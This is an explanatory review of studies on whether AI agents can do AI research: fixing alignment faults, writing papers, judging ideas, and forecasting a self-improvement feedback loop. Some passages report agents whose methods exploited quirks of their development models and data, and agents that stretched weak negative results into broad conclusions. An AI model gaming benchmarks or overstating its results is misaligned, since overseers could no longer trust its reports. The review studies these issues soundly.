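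The researchers also tried one of the leading methods, which had recovered 78% of the original gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they set it up badly, since they tried only the simplest way of getting the model to state its preferences. This one failure is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, especially since the method wasn't their best. But the researchers did find that the agents' ideas tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were developed on, and such ideas are useless to a company if they don't also work on its production models.

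### Fixing ten known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten faults of language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. They then used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

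Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements, each as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. A method that achieved 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although the ordinary average is 27%. An automatic check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

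For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The lack of feedback matters a lot because on three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result would normally change the method and try again, as the agents did.

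The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1 for the best of four equally good human ideas. The unseen benchmark is good evidence that the agents' methods work, but it doesn't correct the size of their lead over people.

Agents have a clearer advantage in cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though the chips would cost extra. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find.

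They also tested whether the agents would do better with a human idea to start from. Thirty runs with an idea did about as well as thirty without, which seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that assigning directions helped. The newer agents may have needed less guidance because they used a stronger model and had already read a survey of published methods. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, since every run drew on the same human literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one approach that built on a published paper.

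A final experiment was closer to real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is much more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to deal with far more than ten faults.

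### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without an automatic score. The agents were given the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results.

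One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is being used on data unlike the examples it was given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems such as a missing system folder that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

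But the graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. The personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and used a small dataset with little justification. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

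The agents' logs show how this happened. The tables agent considered six approaches and rejected them all in the first fourteen hours, using small tests that couldn't show whether the approaches worked. It had more than four days left but never found a new approach, and spent the time gathering more evidence for its negative result. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

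Another AI agent reviewed the agents' drafts about fifteen times. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. It's unclear whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or simply rejects everything.

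Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the poor results. This agent found a suitable real-world dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, although the team published the reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Anthropic had deliberately limited its strongest public model's abilities in AI research, so the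 team couldn't test that model properly.

The experiment also didn't compare the agents with humans. Few people could answer a NeurIPS-level question in six days, and the original research took months. But more time probably wouldn't have helped the agents running Opus 4.8, since they didn't use all the time they had.

### Researchers' everyday tasks

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people choose the research question, and there is no minimum success rate or limit on how much help the system can have. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments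 with less supervision.

To see how well agents do real work, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the tasks its researchers gave them between January and July. The classifier judged whether the agent succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose for tasks of several different lengths.

The earlier figure, that people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, excludes failed tasks. If, for example, agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks and people intervened in 55% of the successes, agents would have completed only about 32% of the tasks unaided. But a researcher may interrupt an agent just to ask for something different, so an intervention doesn't always mean the agent needed help.

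The data also exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removes a lot of exploratory research, where it can be hard to tell whether an agent's explanation of a strange result is right. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hide some of the agents' improvement.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam uses OpenAI's chart to argue that agents are a long way from doing research alone. By his reading, they succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Results for July were similar to those for the whole period. In METR's coding tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview could complete 80% of tasks that take people about three hours.

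OpenAI's text doesn't mention a 15-minute horizon, so the number is Naam's estimate from the graph. The estimate fits OpenAI's statement that agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks, but it fits less easily with the rise in success rates. The estimate and the rise could both be right if agents got better at finishing tasks with help but not alone.

This kind of horizon can also change a lot when performance barely changes. Suppose unaided agents complete 86% of tasks under 15 minutes and 79% of tasks between 15 minutes and an hour. The 80% horizon is then about 15 minutes, but it would be at least an hour if the second figure were 81%.

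Naam accepts that the comparison isn't like for like, but he still concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest. The 15-minute figure can't support that conclusion, since an agent that fails at one in seven very short tasks probably isn't failing because of their length. The request may have been vague, or the agent may not have known something that everyone on the team knew. METR's tasks mostly avoid these problems because they come with full instructions and automatic scoring. If Naam has read the chart correctly, it does show that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long a researcher can let an agent work unsupervised.

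Anthropic reports much better results on its own staff's tasks. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions without needing correction, up from 26% six months earlier, though a Claude model judged the results. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Nobody could have told Claude how to solve the problem, but success was easy to check because the jobs stopped crashing.

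Agents can also speed up research a great deal while needing frequent help. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, much of this came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

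### Why the same model succeeded and failed

The same model, Opus 4.8, beat the human ideas for fixing faults and wrote both of the rejected papers, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks and how the researchers set them up.

An agent with a clear score can see whether its last change helped. The agents fixing faults got a score after every attempt, as did Mythos Preview in the test where it made training code 52 times as fast. The agents writing papers had only reviews, and a tenth "weak reject" doesn't show whether the new draft is closer to an answer than the ninth draft was. With no score to improve, they improved only how carefully they described a weak result.

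Bad judgement matters less when trials are quick. An agent that can test a method in half an hour has time to be wrong over a hundred times. On the personas project, the agent's last attempt at a better result was a nine-hour test on three chips, and when it failed there was no time for another. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faults that appear only after an AI system has been working for days. Much of the research on pre-training also has this difficulty.

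The target also has to be narrow, since an agent can't optimise something as broad as "a publishable answer", but it can't be too narrow. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. The target has to be something an agent can measure that still represents what the researchers want, and in both successful projects people found that target.

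People also checked the results, which was much easier when there was a score. Wen and colleagues could try the agents' methods on new subjects, and understanding and verifying the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. But the two papers needed graders who had worked on the same questions for months. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to supervise, its results can look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company that relied on agents for such research might not find out that the work was going wrong.

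The successful projects had these features together and the failed ones mostly lacked them, so nobody knows which matters most. It's also unclear how much of the research at leading AI companies is open-ended, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If companies can turn most of their research into scored problems, agents could do a large share of it without getting better at open-ended work.

Researchers could repeat the tables project with one change, which would help to separate the explanations. They could give the agent a fixed set of real datasets and a score for how well its detector works, but no hint about the method. If the agent then built a good detector, its main weakness would be turning a question into something it can measure, and people could do that part for it. If it still gave up after a few failed ideas, a better way of scoring its detector wouldn't be enough.

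## Testing whether AI can choose what to research

People chose the research question in all the projects so far. Companies seem to have delegated this choice to AI less than any other part of research. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that agents were choosing research priorities or deciding budgets at any of them.

Research judgement includes choosing a problem, thinking of ideas, predicting which will work, and picking the next experiment once a project is under way. An AI system could have some of these abilities without the others. Researchers have tested all of them fairly directly except choosing a problem.

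### Generating ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one idea each. Each idea had to involve a new way of prompting a language model and address one of seven topics, such as safety or coding. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide which ones people had written, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10.

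The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences could be due to chance.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the system had an advantage in numbers, since it generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest, while each person contributed one. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. However, only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas the system generated were distinct, so generating more would mostly have produced repeats.

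The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group put near the top and bottom. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. AI had generated 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

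| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended lower, but there were so few projects that this gap could be due to chance. Chance may also explain part of the fall, because the AI ideas in the follow-up started about half a point higher for effectiveness than those in the original study. But even from the original study's starting score of 5.5, a fall to 4.1 would be large, and the human ideas' scores hardly changed. The people carrying out the projects probably didn't make the AI ideas worse by changing them. According to *Modeling Authentic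 Research Trajectories* (2026), they changed about three experimental details per project and no algorithms.

In the first study, an idea's overall score closely tracked its scores for novelty and excitement but was almost unrelated to its feasibility. The AI system was therefore good at producing the qualities that reviewers rewarded in written ideas, but those qualities turned out to be poor predictors of which ideas would work.

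Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, but newer systems still have trouble with the details of research ideas. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' ideas with those in human papers based on the same literature. The agents' ideas fully matched 24% of checklist items about the research problem, but only 5% of those about the method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) similarly found, from more than 90,000 proposals, that agents could identify the directions a research community was working on but were much worse at proposing the concrete approaches it later pursued.

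Both studies treat the human choice as the right answer, so an agent with a better idea than the human authors would lose marks. Their results are still consistent with evidence from economics, where *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-written papers trailed human ones by 2.2 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.9 in execution.

### Predicting which ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two methods had done better on the same benchmarks. They took the pairs from conference papers that had compared the methods, so each question had a known answer. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

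Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and other leading models from that period also did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised related papers, which raised its accuracy to 77%. On 45 pairs about language models, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for the majority vote of five experts.

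The lead over the experts is uncertain because it is only 29 correct answers against 22. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, judging other people's ideas. The 77% figure is more reliable because the full test was much larger. If a company had 100 pairs of ideas and enough compute to test one idea from each, it would pick the better idea about 50 times by guessing and about 77 times with a predictor this accurate.

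The advantage would probably be smaller inside a company. Published papers leave out many ideas that failed early, and a company has to judge those too. When Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas, it was 64% accurate.

Kanke tested how well AI models can predict and rank the results of experiments they design themselves. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, were given seven papers from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. It did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Other agents then ran the experiments, including the ones ranked last, and AI auditors judged the results.

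The auditors considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. But the agents weren't very good at predicting which ones these would be. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was a better guide than the experiment the agent had written first. As far as Kanke could measure, the agents' forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans.

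*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how often models agreed with experienced AI safety researchers about which research proposal in each of 92 pairs was better. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them about 77% of the time. Most models were close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing.

This benchmark favours people, because Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a researcher felt confident and had given clearly different scores. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. The test also can't show who is right when a model disagrees with the researchers, because nobody carried out the proposals.

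General-purpose models therefore seem to judge untested ideas poorly. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that training can make them much better at it, at least where there are thousands of outcomes to learn from.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research, using its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered. It gave various Claude models the session up to each of these moments and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

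Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

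If detours and strong moves were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves would win 42% of the time overall. It would win more than half the time only if detours made up more than about two-thirds of decisions. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic tested only these two extremes and many real decisions fall between them.

How the moments were selected matters less for the trend, since every model was tested on the same moments. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the 129 moments than Opus 4.5, which is a real sign of improvement if the judge was reliable.

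A Claude judge might prefer reasoning that resembles its own. The check on strong moves is somewhat reassuring, because a judge that always favoured Claude would not have chosen the researcher 80% of the time. A harder problem is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's detour with a guess about the alternative, which might have led to a longer detour.

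Outsiders can't repeat this test on newer models because the sessions are private. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a similar skill by running the experiments that models chose. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, which was the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments.

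The result is a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, averaging 2.3 with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison was demanding because it set the model's average performance against the best human attempt at each task.

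In Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress, experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. If AI chose every experiment at a company and kept this 2.3-fold advantage, progress would be about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45).

AI would probably have less of an advantage in a company's real research, which often lacks the quick, reliable scores these tasks had. In a harder version of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the model how they would score its work. The multiplier for Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts, who had faced only the easier version, might also have done worse on the harder one.

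The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have matched the expert's final score many hours earlier.

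Models have also become better at predicting how an experiment will turn out. Their accuracy is now about halfway between that of assuming the next score will equal the last one and the best that random variation allows. But they are still worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

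Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 model submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, as 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing method and 8% changed part of one. The lack of new components doesn't show that models can't invent, because forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something and make it work.

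### Choosing the problem

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark sets the problem in advance, so it can't show whether AI would have chosen a good one. Kanke's study comes closer to testing this, because the agents received a paper and decided for themselves what to investigate. About 66% of their experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction.

Many of the proposals were predictable. Kanke had the models list obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 44% of the experiments matched an item on those lists. The four larger models each attempted one paper twice, once alone and once as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were more original, producing two-thirds of the experiments that reviewers judged both non-obvious and more than a check of the paper, though the reviewers were also AI models.

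If agents tend to have the same ideas, a thousand copies will explore fewer directions than a thousand different people would. A company could reduce the problem by assigning each copy a different direction, as Anthropic's researchers did in the weak-to-strong project, but then people would be choosing the directions.

Even the agents in Kanke's study worked within an assigned subject. A research director has a much wider choice, such as whether to spend the next year on better data, a new architecture or reasoning. No test described here covers decisions of that size. Such a test would be hard to design because a company can observe only the result of the option it chose.

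### Why judgement may be hard to automate

An AI system can learn to code by running tests that take seconds, but it may take months and an expensive training run to find out whether a decision about research direction was right. Wen and colleagues trained their predictor on 6,000 outcomes, which a company making 50 major research bets a year would need 120 years to collect.

Discoveries as important as the Transformer are rarer still. An AI system can read about these few successes, but researchers rarely publish the ideas that looked equally promising at the time and failed. Without records of those failures, the system can't easily learn what distinguished the successes.

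Some of the relevant knowledge isn't written down. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, describes the view that good judgement comes from long immersion in a community, where people form intuitions they find hard to put into words. A researcher might also know that a colleague tried an idea last year and quietly gave up on it. This may become less of an obstacle as people do more research through agents, which record what they try and why. Anthropic made its test of next-step decisions from such records, and a company could also train models on them.

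The blog post's author used to believe that AI could never learn taste, but no longer does.

Scale causes a different problem. Most experiments that take little compute use small models, so a system trained on their results would learn which ideas work at that size. More of these results wouldn't teach it which gains disappear in larger models or which appear only there.

Researchers are looking for alternatives to slow feedback on research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gathers outcomes from public leaderboards, which contain many results from experiments that have already been run. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citation counts to train a model to judge ideas, and reports that the model's judgements generalize to later papers and unfamiliar fields. But citations partly measure popularity, while a company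 mainly wants to know whether an idea will save compute.

Human researchers learn judgement despite slow feedback, few major discoveries and mostly small experiments, so these obstacles don't make it impossible to learn. But they may mean that AI needs to learn more from each result than it does now. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that AI companies may not yet be training directly for judgement, in which case the improvement so far may be a by-product of general progress.

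### A comparison with mathematics

Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, and a correct proof doesn't stop working at a larger scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, not all of them verified. Assessing that many AI research papers would be much harder, because checking each claim could take a training run.

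Checking a proof shows whether it is correct, but not whether the result matters. The number of manuscripts also doesn't show how much AI contributed to choosing the problems.

Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the Erdős problems, a set of open questions posed by Paul Erdős. Before OpenAI's release, Tao said that AI had helped solve about fifty of them and that some six hundred remained. He thought AI was very good at going through the list and solving the easiest problems, but "really bad at creating partial progress" or identifying intermediate steps to work on first.

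Finding a useful intermediate step in a proof takes much the same judgement as choosing the next experiment. AI research may even have an advantage over mathematics, because a training experiment can show that a change helped a little, while a proof checker rejects an almost complete proof just as it rejects a hopeless one. But a small improvement may be noise, a problem that valid proofs don't have.

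If AI solved every Erdős problem, that would show that AI can make discoveries people had failed to make for decades. It would be weaker evidence that AI can choose what to research, because Erdős had already chosen the questions.

### Whether the remaining human work sets the pace

Anthropic and its critics mostly agree that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it, but they disagree about how much that will slow progress.

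Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that AI can automate much of the incremental work between them. It estimates that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Anthropic says that even if Claude never develops good judgement, people could spend most of their time choosing directions and each direct far more research than before. It also thinks AI may learn judgement, as it learned to explain jokes and solve riddles after failing at them for a time.

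AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is making research much easier. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a newsletter that summarises the argument, lists several sources of friction. Automated research can lower a model's test loss without making the model more useful to people. In post-training, much of the difficulty is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging other abilities. Teams inside a company will also keep competing for compute. Each case requires someone to weigh goals against each other, which can't be done with a single score.

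Anthropic and Lambert could both be right about different periods. Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does the other 95% instantly. By Amdahl's law, research would then go 20 times as fast if there were enough chips, which would be an enormous acceleration, as Anthropic expects. After that, faster agents would add nothing, and the pace would depend entirely on the people choosing directions, which is Lambert's concern. Automating everything except judgement would therefore speed up research greatly, but only up to a limit, whereas Anthropic describes a "compounding acceleration".

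Critics can also question whether the human part would stay at 5%. Running twenty times as many experiments produces twenty times as many results for someone to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. If people have to spend longer choosing among these ideas and projects, the maximum speedup is less than 20-fold.

Anthropic's best reply is that AI can also take over part of the choosing. If people had to do only 1% of the original work, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 100. The recent results on choosing experiments support this reply for problems with a clear score, but much less for the trade-offs Lambert has in mind, which those tests leave out.

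A company could learn who is right by keeping the same number of people in charge of research directions while its agents improve. If each new generation of agents kept raising the rate of progress for a given amount of experiment compute, the remaining human work would not be what limits progress. If that rate levelled off and rose again only when the company added people with good judgement, Lambert would be right.

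The company could also test the choice of research direction. Senior researchers and agents would each propose a list of directions without seeing the other's, and the company would fund a random selection from each list. Every project would get the same amount of compute and the same agents to do the work. After a year, the company would compare how much compute the improvements from each list saved in a full-size training run.

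Willison (2026) quotes a prediction, apparently by Anthropic, that Claude will find improvements of this kind "entirely by itself". If the agents' directions saved as much compute as the researchers' did, that prediction would look much more plausible. The company would need to fund many directions, because one exceptional idea from either side could decide the result. If neither side had such an idea that year, the experiment would provide little evidence about who is more likely to find the next Transformer.

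## Forecasting when AI's share would become the larger one

AI could pass two milestones. The first comes when AI more than doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that its counterfactual share passes half. People's counterfactual share could still be over 90% at that point. The second, when AI's share overtakes people's, comes only when AI alone would make more progress than people alone. With two contributors, this second milestone always falls at the same point under the counterfactual and Shapley measures.

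### The latest reading

The first milestone may be close. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

If the old pace of progress is set to 1, the current pace is 1.9. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI's contribution 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the current 1.9, or 38% of all progress in capabilities. If a third of the old pace came from training compute, as in Redwood Research's rough split, and AI hasn't changed that part, AI's contribution is 0.72 of the remaining 1.57, or 46% of algorithmic progress. The two ends of METR's interval give 34% and 58%.

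These percentages depend on METR's guess of 80% and will be too low if AI was already helping noticeably before October 2025. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

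### How a share becomes a path

A forecaster starting from today's share has to weigh the feedback loop between better models and better algorithms against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The easiest ideas are found first, so each further gain takes more research.

Suppose a company triples its algorithmic efficiency in 12 months, and the next tripling needs three times as much research effort. The company hires nobody and buys no chips, so any extra effort has to come from its improved AI. If the improved AI triples the company's research effort, the second tripling also takes 12 months. The table shows what happens if it doubles or quadruples that effort instead.

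| | AI doubles research effort with each tripling | AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| First tripling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second tripling | 18 months | 9 months |
| Third tripling | 27 months | 6.75 months |
| AI's counterfactual share during the third | 75% | 94% |

AI's share rises whether the effect fades, as in the first case, or grows, as in the second. AI could therefore come to account for most algorithmic progress even as that progress slows.

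Cunningham and colleagues express the dividing line with elasticities. An elasticity here is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount of efficiency that researchers add per year and C is the capability of the models, then progress accelerates by itself when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and it is low when ideas get harder to find. The product describes the loop through AI, in which more efficient algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find more algorithms. The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate stays steady only if the yearly addition grows as fast as the total. In the example, the first term is 0, and the product is 0.63 when AI doubles research effort and 1.26 when AI quadruples it.

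The condition holds the number of people and chips fixed, but AI companies have been expanding both. If the company in the first case also tripled its staff and chips, research effort would grow sixfold while the difficulty grew threefold, and the pace would double. A measured speed-up of about 2 could therefore come from a loop that would fade without more people and chips. We could distinguish that loop from a self-sustaining one only if a shortage of power or money stopped the growth in chips.

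If the quadrupling in the second case continued forever, the triplings would become so short that infinitely many of them would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind, which reaches infinity in a finite time, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The paper emphasises how long each trip around the loop takes. If training, testing and deploying a new model takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four rounds a year, however much each one achieves.

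### A first calibration

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experiment compute and AI labour into a single quantity called research effort, R. The condition then becomes

return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They estimate ε(C, A) at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and Epoch AI's capability index.

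The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate how much each point has been worth by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI's help grew from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%, compounded. This estimate is rough because the fourfold figure describes a different model, Mythos Preview. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening. For instance, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1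 to GPT-2.

Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call this calibration "very loose". The next table shows how much the strength of the loop, which needs to reach 1, changes when one or two of the inputs change.

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| The paper's own values | 0.56 |
| Faster researchers raise research effort with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year instead of 3× | 1.18 |
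| Researcher uplift is 1.55 instead of 4, with the same exponent of 0.55 | 0.10 |

Published estimates support all of these changes, so the calibration can't yet rule out either a weak loop or one that already sustains itself. The newest survey results don't help much. Staff reports suggest that Anthropic's latest internal model doubled research effort compared with Mythos 5. If that is right, the loop was above the threshold as long as the two models are less than 4.5 index points apart, or less than 2.5 points if the 0.55 exponent applies.

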